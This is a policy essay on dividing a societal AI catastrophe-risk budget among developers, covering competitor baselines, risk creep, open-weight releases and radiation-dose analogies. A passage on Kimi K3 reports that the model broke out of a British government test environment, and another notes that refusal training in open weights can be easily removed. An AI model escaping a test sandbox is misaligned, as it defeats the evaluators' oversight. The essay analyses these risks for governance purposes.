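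Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, similarly warns that a fixed historical standard could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards.

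The argument about wasted safeguards is good when its assumptions hold, and the next part of this section examines them. The argument about who stays at the frontier is harder to judge, because it depends on the careful company being safer than whoever would replace it, and every company can claim to be safer. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. Strict safeguards also aren't always a handicap. Williams and colleagues note that a good safety record can attract customers and prepare a company for future rules.

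Williams and Freund still think the collective problem is real. They were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive, partly because they doubted the company would ever have kept its promise to pause. Under the old rules, a company that wanted to continue would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding only a little risk, even when it wasn't. An honest admission that the total risk is too high is more useful to a regulator than a promise with an exception the company can easily claim.

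But all of these arguments assume that a company has to accept its rivals' behaviour, and a public authority doesn't have to. In the misuse example, the authority could require the fifth developer to stop 99 out of 100 attackers, as the others do. "They will do it anyway" may be a reasonable consideration for a company that can't control its rivals, but it is a poor reason for a regulator that could restrain both companies to approve the next model.

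### What a company would have to know

A company that accepts the argument still needs to know a lot before it can safely act on it, starting with whether the rival's model is as capable as it thinks. If it overestimates the rival, it may relax its own precautions without good reason. Published test results may not be comparable, and some may overstate what a model can do. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.

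The company also has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It could underestimate them, because companies keep some of their measures secret and outsiders can't observe all of a model's behaviour. Two developers may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to assess their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to assess someone else's reliably.

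The hardest thing to establish is that weaker safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged. For misuse, this requires at least three conditions:

- **Awareness:** attackers know that the rival's risky model exists. Many may not, and may use a famous model instead. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards, these attackers get help that they would otherwise have missed.
- **Low switching costs:** attackers can easily move to the rival's model. This is usually true, but someone used to a simple chat app might struggle to run an open-weight model on rented computers.
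- **No complementarities:** attackers gain nothing from using two risky models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

Accidents mostly fail the test too. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. Loss of control is worse, because a second model that also has a 1% chance of escaping control could roughly double the risk, and two escaped models might help each other.

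These conditions are especially doubtful when the careless rival is new and small. Suppose accidents depend on use, and established companies cause a total risk of 1% a year. A newcomer that is twice as risky per use takes 2% of the market from them:

98% × 1% + 2% × 2% = 1.02%

The newcomer has barely changed the total risk. But if the established companies use it as their baseline and let their own safeguards decline almost to its level, the total rises to nearly 2%, and almost all of the increase comes from them. OpenAI's rule should forbid this because the overall risk would clearly increase, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has.

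### How small increases accumulate

Even perfect assessments wouldn't keep total risk within a budget. Suppose companies treat any increase below 0.05 percentage points as negligible, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.04 points to the yearly risk from everything already available. Each model passes the test, but together they add 0.4 points. After three rounds of releases, the increase is 1.2 points, more than the whole 1% budget. Four companies releasing at the same pace would have added 0.48 points.

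A company can also divide one large increase into small ones. A model that adds 0.20 points at once would fail the 0.05 test, but five successive versions that add 0.04 each would pass, since each version becomes part of the baseline for the next. A limit on how much risk each company may add per year would prevent this, but ten companies that each add 0.05 points a year would still use up the budget in two years.

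The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep" and recognises it as a weakness of marginal risk assessments. It suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would help prevent safeguards from weakening with each new model. But total risk could still grow, as it could under any limit that applies to companies individually.

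Safeguards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues worry that if a single company abandons safety norms, many others could lower their safeguards at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent this. The promise works better if companies can measure each other's safeguards accurately, since companies that all stay more protective than the worst rival can't push one another below its level. But each new developer with worse safeguards than any before it lowers that level.

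Measurement errors could start a race even without a careless newcomer. Suppose two companies' safeguards both have a strength of 100 on some scale, but each company always underestimates the other's by 5%. One believes its rival's are at 95 and lowers its own to just above that. The other then estimates its rival's at about 90 and does the same. After ten such moves the level is around 60, although each company believed throughout that it was the more careful one. Competition makes such errors more likely, because a company that believes its rival is careless can justify spending less on its own safeguards.

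A competitor baseline would look odd in most other dangerous industries. A virology laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless. Williams and colleagues do find somewhat similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may seem to add little risk, but strict regulators oversee that work. European transport rules also set a relative standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That standard compares newcomers with accepted practice, whereas a competitor baseline may compare a company with the least careful firm in the market.

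Courts have also dealt with companies that each claim to have made no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him. A company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it because of a rival might be in an even weaker position, since it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

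Dividing blame among companies doesn't make a large risk small either. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, depending on the definition. If AI carried a 20% yearly risk of catastrophe and ten developers contributed equally, each would be responsible for about 2%, twice the total budget in the running example.

An authority could avoid the accumulation by keeping the running total described above, but it would then have to treat companies differently depending on when they arrived. If earlier releases had already used 0.98 of the one available point, it would have to refuse a newcomer's model that adds 0.04, even though it had approved much riskier models before. It could make room by requiring the earlier companies to reduce their risk, but then it would need to decide how much each should cut.

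## Why open-weight releases are hard to charge to a budget

A running total of risk works best when developers can undo their mistakes. If a closed model turns out to be riskier than its developer's share allows, the developer can lower the total by strengthening the safeguards, banning dangerous users or switching the model off. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. The authority therefore has to set the charge before the release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

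### What publication changes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties of open-weight models, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. More people can get the model, they can customise it more, and they can adapt and run it on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor how people use it.

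Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models on their own computers, which also makes the risk harder to estimate. A developer that keeps its weights private may notice a user who asks hundreds of questions about the same virus, and an authority could require it to report such cases. If the same person runs an open-weight model at home, the developer has no record of the questions to report.

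An attacker may use a modified version of the model that the developer tested. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with access to the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An inspector therefore has to judge the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly make. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Closed models have this problem too, but their developers can act on what they learn later.

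Size still limits who can run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Ordinary home computers can't run a model that large, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which can monitor what they do with it. But a well-funded attacker can buy or rent the machines needed to run it.

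### How long the risk lasts

Suppose each open-weight release adds 0.10 percentage points to the total annual risk, and developers publish one such model every year. The figures here and in the other worked examples are illustrative. If the risk from each release never fades, the releases use 0.10 points of the budget in the first year, 0.20 in the second and the whole 1% in the tenth, even though no model was more dangerous than the first.

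If the risk from each model halves every year instead, the total levels off at 0.20 points. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the total levels off at 1 point. So the authority needs to know both how large the risk is at the start and how fast it falls.

An old model may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, but it may also become more dangerous as computing gets cheaper and people build better tools around it. Attackers may abandon it for a newer model, but that shifts the risk to the newer model rather than reducing the total.

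### Permanent risk or early risk

A developer can reply that someone else would soon have published an equally capable model. On this view, the release brings forward a risk that was coming anyway, so only the risk during the extra time should count against the budget.

Suppose a frontier developer publishes a model that adds 0.30 points a year for as long as people can use it. If a rival would certainly have published an equivalent four months later, the release is responsible for only four months of risk:

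0.30 × 4/12 = 0.10 points, once

| What would have happened otherwise (illustrative) | Charge in the first year | Charge in each later year | Ten years, by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes an equivalent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| A rival certainly does after four months | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A rival certainly does after seven months | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| A rival does after four months with 80% probability, otherwise nobody does | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

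The length of the delay matters less than whether the rival would have published. Lengthening the delay from four months to seven adds 0.075 points, but a one-in-five chance that nobody else publishes makes the ten-year charge almost seven times as large.

Charging only for early risk also leaves most of the risk charged to no one. After the four months, society bears 0.30 points of risk every year. The developer that published first can say this risk would have arisen anyway, and its rival can say the risk already existed. An authority that accepts both excuses has to subtract the 0.30 points from the budget everyone else shares.

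The excuse is better when the rival is abroad, because the authority can't refuse the rival's release as well.

Even then, the first release may have helped the rival, because other developers can study published weights and build on them. If a release makes each later generation of open models arrive a month sooner, it adds a month of early risk for every generation, so the charge for the first four months is too small.

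### How far behind open models are

The four-month lag in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

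"Not significantly better" is a generous test for the open models. When Epoch AI required an open model's estimated score to exceed that of the model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks, and it matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the main network test, it did worse than a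 seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been at the frontier at its own release.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that its result can't be used to predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

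Official American estimates are at the longer end. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. According to Signal and Syntax, CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier across several fields. If the rival in the example needed eight months instead of four, the charge for early risk would double to 0.20 points.

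These lags measure how much sooner a danger would arrive if a company at the frontier published its best model. Most open-weight developers publish models that are already behind the frontier, so the effect of their releases depends instead on how soon the next comparable open model would come out. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking in June, but another Chinese model had overtaken it by the end of July, so withholding GLM-5.2 might have delayed open models with that level of skill by only a month or two.

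The lag can also depend on what closed developers do. The Decoder suggests that some open models may catch up by learning from closed models' answers. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so its models' public answers teach imitators little about it. If this explanation is right, an open model could match the best closed models at ordinary programming but remain well behind them at attacking software.

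### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers studied how dangerous the larger one could become if someone were determined to misuse it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tested a worst-case version of that model on biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model, and with open models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

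Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on practical biology questions, and that the other leading open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

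OpenAI was right to test a worst-case version of the model, because it could not take the release back. But the study relied on a competitor baseline, so it did not establish the total risk, and the comparison with o3 is of little use for estimating the risk from a model whose use, unlike o3's, is not monitored.

Newer models have overtaken gpt-oss, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. An attacker today would have little reason to choose gpt-oss, which fits the view that its release at most made some risk arrive sooner. But the danger is still growing if every open model is harmless only because a stronger one has replaced it.

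### The release of Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish its weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within a day, the model replaced Anthropic's best model at the top of a widely watched programming leaderboard, The Wire China reports.

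Officials had eleven days to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out. The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

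A regulator could read these results in two ways, depending on which models K3 is compared with. K3 was clearly weaker than the closed frontier models and seemed to add nothing new. But UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' full ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which the public versions keep on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a would-be attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, which K3 outperformed.

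Demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers. The company stopped taking new subscribers within days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot couldn't. So people setting a budget can't estimate an open model's use from the size of its developer, because a small company's model can be used, and misused, far more than the company's own computers could support.

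Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence. In August an American security firm reported that K3 had also broken out of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Neither that report nor any later evaluation could affect the copies people had already downloaded. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise that restricting such releases is one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for doing it.

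Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed hacking-related data from its training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified the figures.

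The precaution probably helped, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed K3 on that test. Moonshot measured its 9.5-point reduction against a model it never published, whereas a risk budget requires comparing the new model with what people could already download. By that comparison, the risk charged to the budget went up. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* also finds K3.1 Pro only a few points behind one of Anthropic's strongest closed models on a key hacking benchmark.

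### Who should be charged

Responsibility for an attack can be hard to assign, as a case in last autumn's news suggests. Hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If a similar attack caused the catastrophe the budget covers, one company might have published the model, a second modified it, a third rented out the computers, and the hackers carried out the attack.

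The best reason to charge the company that published the model is that it made the last decision an authority could have checked. But the company is then charged for what strangers do with the model, and it can't reduce that charge by behaving well after the release. And if a start-up publishes a dangerous model and goes bankrupt two years later, its share of the budget disappears while the model stays in circulation.

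The authority can charge people who modify open models only if it can find them. A company that sells a medical version of an open model under its own name can report what it changed, but someone who modifies a model in private to help with a weapon won't report it.

Hosting companies are easier to find, especially for models that need many expensive chips. A developer can keep some control over these companies through its licence. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro requires a company that offers the model as a service and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An authority could require similar agreements to include monitoring, but they would cover only large commercial hosts, not a criminal group with its own machines.

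Users who misuse a model are the most obviously guilty, and criminal law already deals with them. But punishing them after a catastrophe doesn't restore the risk budget, and they don't hold shares of it.

As a reasonable compromise, the authority would charge the original developer, before publication, for all the misuse and private modification it can foresee. It would charge public modifiers and hosts only for risk they add beyond that. The authority would need to avoid charging for the same risk twice. If it has already charged the developer for the possibility that someone will train the model to be better at biology, the budget already includes the risk from a company that later does so.

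None of this helps when the developer is in another country, as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are for British and American regulators. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting looks like a natural chokepoint for large models, since a government can regulate data centres on its own territory wherever the weights came from.

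### Counting a thousand versions of one model

A popular open model can have thousands of modified versions. If the authority charged 0.10 percentage points for each, ten versions would use up the whole 1% budget. If it charged 0.10 points for the model and all its versions together, someone could publish a much more dangerous version without using any more of the budget.

Attackers can usually pick the version that suits them best, so a model family's misuse risk is closer to that of its most dangerous version than to the sum of all of them. Suppose the original model adds 0.10 points of risk, 999 modified versions make no attack easier, and one more version raises the family's risk to 0.14. The family should be charged 0.14 in total, with the extra 0.04 charged to whoever published that last version. A version that enables a different kind of attack needs its own charge, because it may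 attract different attackers.

Accidents depend more on how widely people use a model than on how many versions of it exist. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download may serve a million customers of a hosting company while another may never be run.

A new version can remove a flaw in the original model or keep it. If a thousand companies build products on the same weights, a single weakness could cause all of those products to fail.

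### When one mistaken developer is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

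Suppose several developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is

1 − 0.95^*N*

If each developer is independently wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one makes a bad release is about 19% with four developers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. To keep that chance at 5% with ten developers, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. New entrants therefore make a bad release more likely even if they are as careful as everyone else.

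The 40% figure assumes that developers judge independently. Developers that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their judgements always agreed, the chance would stay at 5% however many developers there were. The real figure is probably between 5% and 40%, though developers also differ in how much risk they are willing to accept, and sharing tests would not remove that difference.

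The curse gets worse if developers expect to be charged only for early risk. Each can reason that one of the other nine will probably publish something similar, so its own release hardly matters. If this reasoning raises each developer's chance of publishing from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes rises from 40% to 80%, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

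Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity. Roughly, someone who could act alone should defer to what the group would decide. A developer that is the only one willing to publish should suspect that it has missed something. Requiring everyone's agreement would block too many safe models. If ten developers judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly fearing a safe model, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. A majority vote does much better. If each developer also has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least six of the ten do so is about three in a million, although shared mistakes would make it much higher in practice.

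Some Chinese developers have recently become more cautious. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, as Ding and Anderson report. But in Moonshot's own comparison, a DeepSeek model scored 85.7% on the hacking test, while K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Even if several companies are cautious, they can't offset the risk created by one that publishes a more dangerous model.

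A government can solve this problem within its borders by taking the decision away from individual developers. China's government has not settled on an approach. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger control of AI in a speech the day after K3's launch. In the autumn, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad.

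### What open weights may prevent

An open-weight release can reduce risk as well as add to it. AISI, which tests open models for their dangers, also lists their benefits: organisations can run them without sending private data to a supplier, no supplier can change or withdraw them, and they allow safety research, including some of AISI's own, that requires access to the weights.

Defenders may benefit too. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. Open models can also be very cheap, which helps underfunded hospitals as well as underfunded criminals. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

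A budget could in principle give credit for such benefits. If a release adds 0.10 points of misuse risk but helps defenders remove 0.15 points of risk from other sources, the total falls by 0.05 points, and refusing the release would make society less safe. However, there is little evidence on whether releases produce these benefits.

Much of the modern debate goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asked critics to be specific about marginal risk. Under its framework, an analyst picks a particular threat and assesses how much of it exists without open models, how well existing defences work, how much risk open models add and how easily society could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was mostly insufficient to answer these questions. Their complaint about vague warnings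 was fair, but a lack of evidence that open models add risk doesn't show that they add little.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cited their work in judging that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the marginal risks, but added that this could change. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures and warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American. Models had become far more capable by then, but he had also joined a company that competes with open models, so his change of mind is weak evidence either way.

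Others think restricting open models is the greater danger. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from November 2026, argues that limits on open models would threaten innovation and liberty, and that a variety of models protects people from government interference with their access to information. A budget for catastrophes doesn't measure these benefits. If society values them enough, it has reason to accept a higher ceiling, but they don't make any particular release less dangerous.

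Zhang doubts that open access still favours defenders. An attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to guard against every method and can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the most important systems. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI helps attackers more, at least in the short term.

The lag between closed and open models could give defenders some of the benefit without the full risk. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic has used its Mythos Preview model this way, giving it only to selected organisations for defensive work. This is a good reason to delay releasing a model with new hacking skills. Small organisations without this early access benefit less, and may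 have to wait for an open model to protect themselves.

The balance between attack and defence also differs between catastrophes. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so a tool that also helps defenders may remove much of the danger it creates. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and a published model that helps someone make a new virus doesn't speed up every step of that work. An authority should therefore be much more reluctant to credit a release with improving defence against engineered pandemics than against hacking.

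## Shrinking every developer's share

The simplest way to make room for a new developer is to divide the same budget among more developers. In the running example of 1% a year, equal shares are 0.25% with four developers, 0.20% with five and 0.10% with ten. This dilution keeps the total within 1% however many developers arrive, as long as each stays within its share. The AI risk figures here and below are illustrative.

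The burden falls partly on companies that have done nothing new. In other industries, as Koessler and colleagues describe, a company often compares its estimated risk with a threshold, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and repeats the process. Under equal re-division, an AI company could pass this check in January and fail it in June because another developer had reached the frontier.

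### What a smaller share demands

Suppose a developer's whole 0.25% share comes from misuse, and its safeguards stop 99% of attackers. To reduce its share to 0.20%, it has to stop 99.2% of them, and to reduce it to 0.10%, it has to stop 99.6%. Going from 99% to 99.6% is an increase of only 0.6 percentage points, but it means stopping six in ten of the attackers who currently get through, who are presumably the most skilled.

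A developer that can't improve its safeguards enough can narrow access instead, for example by offering the riskiest functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. If half of its risk came from anonymous accounts, closing them would cut its risk to 0.125%. That would be low enough for eight developers to share the budget, but not ten.

The last resort is to withdraw a model that people already use, which hurts every customer who has built a product on it. A developer that has published its weights can't do this. Suppose one of ten developers has published a model that carries a 0.15% risk. That developer can't get down to its equal share of 0.10%, so the other nine have to divide the remaining 0.85% and get about 0.094% each. Equal re-division then shrinks the shares of careful companies because of someone else's release.

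### Risk the authority can't control

A national authority can't hand out the whole 1%, because some of the risk comes from foreign models and from weights that people have already downloaded. Subtracting this uncontrolled risk leaves the residual budget. If the uncontrolled risk is 0.4%, five domestic developers split the remaining 0.6% and get 0.12% each.

| Domestic developers (illustrative) | Share of the full 1% | Share if 0.4% is uncontrolled |
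|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.03% |

A foreign release can shrink domestic developers' shares as much as a new rival does. If five developers divide 0.6% equally, each gets 0.12%, and a sixth developer reduces each share to 0.10%. A foreign open-weight model that adds 0.10 percentage points of risk has the same effect, because it leaves the original five with 0.5% to divide.

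The subtraction also changes how companies gain from describing other developers' models. A company gains under a competitor baseline if its rivals' models seem dangerous, but a residual budget gives domestic companies a reason to describe foreign models as harmless, since a lower estimate of foreign risk leaves more of the budget for them. They may sometimes be right that the subtraction is too large. If the same attackers would use either a foreign model or a domestic one, subtracting the foreign model's risk from the budget and then subtracting all of the domestic model's risk counts some of the risk twice.

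### When nothing is left

Suppose the uncontrolled part grows to 1.2%. Society would then exceed its limit even if every domestic developer shut down, so no share is left for any of them. A strict reading of the budget would forbid all frontier development at home. There is some logic to this, since each domestic developer would add to a risk that is already excessive. But a ban would not reduce the 1.2%, and few governments would tolerate it for long.

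The authority could raise the ceiling to 1.8%, which would give the five developers their 0.12% back. That is legitimate if society has really decided to accept more risk. But a ceiling that rises whenever foreign risk does is effectively a competitor baseline. It would be more honest to keep 1% as the stated ceiling, admit that society has exceeded it, and set a separate, temporary limit on what domestic developers may add. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guide, *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment*, makes a similar separation by leaving natural background radiation out of the public's dose limit. Unlike background radiation, though, foreign AI risk is something governments can negotiate over.

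An international limit would let the authority restrict some of the risk that it now has to subtract. Countries would then have to agree on how to divide the budget, which is unlikely to be easier than dividing it among companies. Under the IAEA's guide on radiation protection, a government has to assess the effects of its radiation sources on other countries and arrange to exchange information with the countries affected. A similar requirement for AI would be a more modest first step, and would at least improve the estimate that each authority subtracts.

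A country can spend on defence without anyone else's consent. Suppose all the risk comes from engineered pandemics, and better vaccines and monitoring halve the chance that any attack becomes a catastrophe. The uncontrolled part of the risk falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. Five domestic developers each add 0.06% instead of 0.12%, so the total is 0.9%, which is back within society's limit. Defence has the great advantage of working against attacks that use anyone's models, including models that no government controls. It would help much less against an AI system escaping human control, so a country that worries mainly about that would depend more on an international limit. In either case, a country should raise its limit on total risk only as a last resort.

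### Planning for developers that haven't arrived

An authority could avoid repeated cuts by deciding in advance how many developers to plan for. If it plans for eight, each gets 0.125%, even while there are only four. Those four use half the budget, and the next four can arrive without reducing anyone's share. If only five ever come, they have to be stricter than the budget requires, and 0.375 percentage points go unused. If ten come, the total reaches 1.25% unless the authority divides the budget again.

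Overestimating the number of developers is safer than underestimating it, but it makes each developer's share smaller. Shares set for fifty developers would be 0.02% each, which might amount to a ban on frontier models.

Forecasts give the authority only a rough idea of what number to choose. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much computation the world would use for AI and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. They counted models above two regulatory thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and an American export framework from the end of the Biden administration used 10^26.

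| Models released by the end of the year | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The top of each 2028 interval is about three times the bottom. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified.

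Early counts fitted the forecast reasonably well. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025 there were about 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace there would have been around 55 by December, which is above the forecast's median but inside its interval. Only two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then. There doesn't appear to be a comparable public count for late 2026, so it isn't clear whether the forecast for this year is holding up. Kumar and Manning also checked their intervals against the real figures for 2020 to 2023, and all of the figures fell inside, but the check is weakened by their having fitted the model to data from the same years.

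Dividing a risk budget among developers requires a count of developers, not models, because one company can release many models. The forecast allows an indirect estimate. It assumes that the largest training run of a year uses between 5% and 50% of all the computation used to train released models. At most two developers could train a model of that size if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%. Splitting the running example's budget equally would then give each developer between 0.05% and 0.5%.

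The number also depends on how the authority defines the frontier. The count keeps growing if it includes every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If it includes only new models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year until 2028, though the intervals run from 6 to 35. A steady number makes a budget easier to divide, but models would drop out of the count because bigger ones had appeared, without becoming any less dangerous.

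### How radiation rules leave room for other sources

In radiation protection, several sources share one fixed limit. Under the IAEA's guide, a member of the public may receive at most 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from all planned sources together, such as power stations and hospital X-ray rooms. Regulators can add up doses because they assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose at low levels. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) maintains this assumption, according to UK government advice. On that assumption, 0.3 mSv from one source and 0.2 mSv from another are together as harmful as 0.5 mSv from one.

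To keep a person's total dose below 1 mSv, regulators set a lower value for each source, called a dose constraint. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that a constraint of 0.3 mSv had been proposed earlier and that the ICRP was moving towards 1 mSv. The IAEA recommends a value between 0.1 mSv and just under 1 mSv. At 0.3 mSv, three sources could each give the same person the full amount and still leave 0.1 mSv for a later source.

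The regulator picks the value by considering who else might expose the same people. It should account for possible future sources at the planning stage, so that a newcomer doesn't necessarily force older sources to cut back. On a shared nuclear site, it should assume that the other installations contribute to the dose. For a uranium mine in an extremely remote area, it can ignore other local sources. Most AI developers are like installations on a shared site, wherever their offices are, because an engineered pandemic would threaten the same people whichever company's model helped cause it.

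Exceeding a dose limit is illegal, but an operator that exceeds only a dose constraint hasn't broken the law. It should instead face an investigation and, if necessary, make changes at the site. An AI authority could similarly investigate developers that exceed their shares and keep the total as the hard limit. That would suit rough estimates better than fining a company whose estimate rose from 0.20% to 0.21%. But someone would still have to notice when the total was too high, which is probably harder for AI than for radiation, where regulators can at least monitor radioactive discharges.

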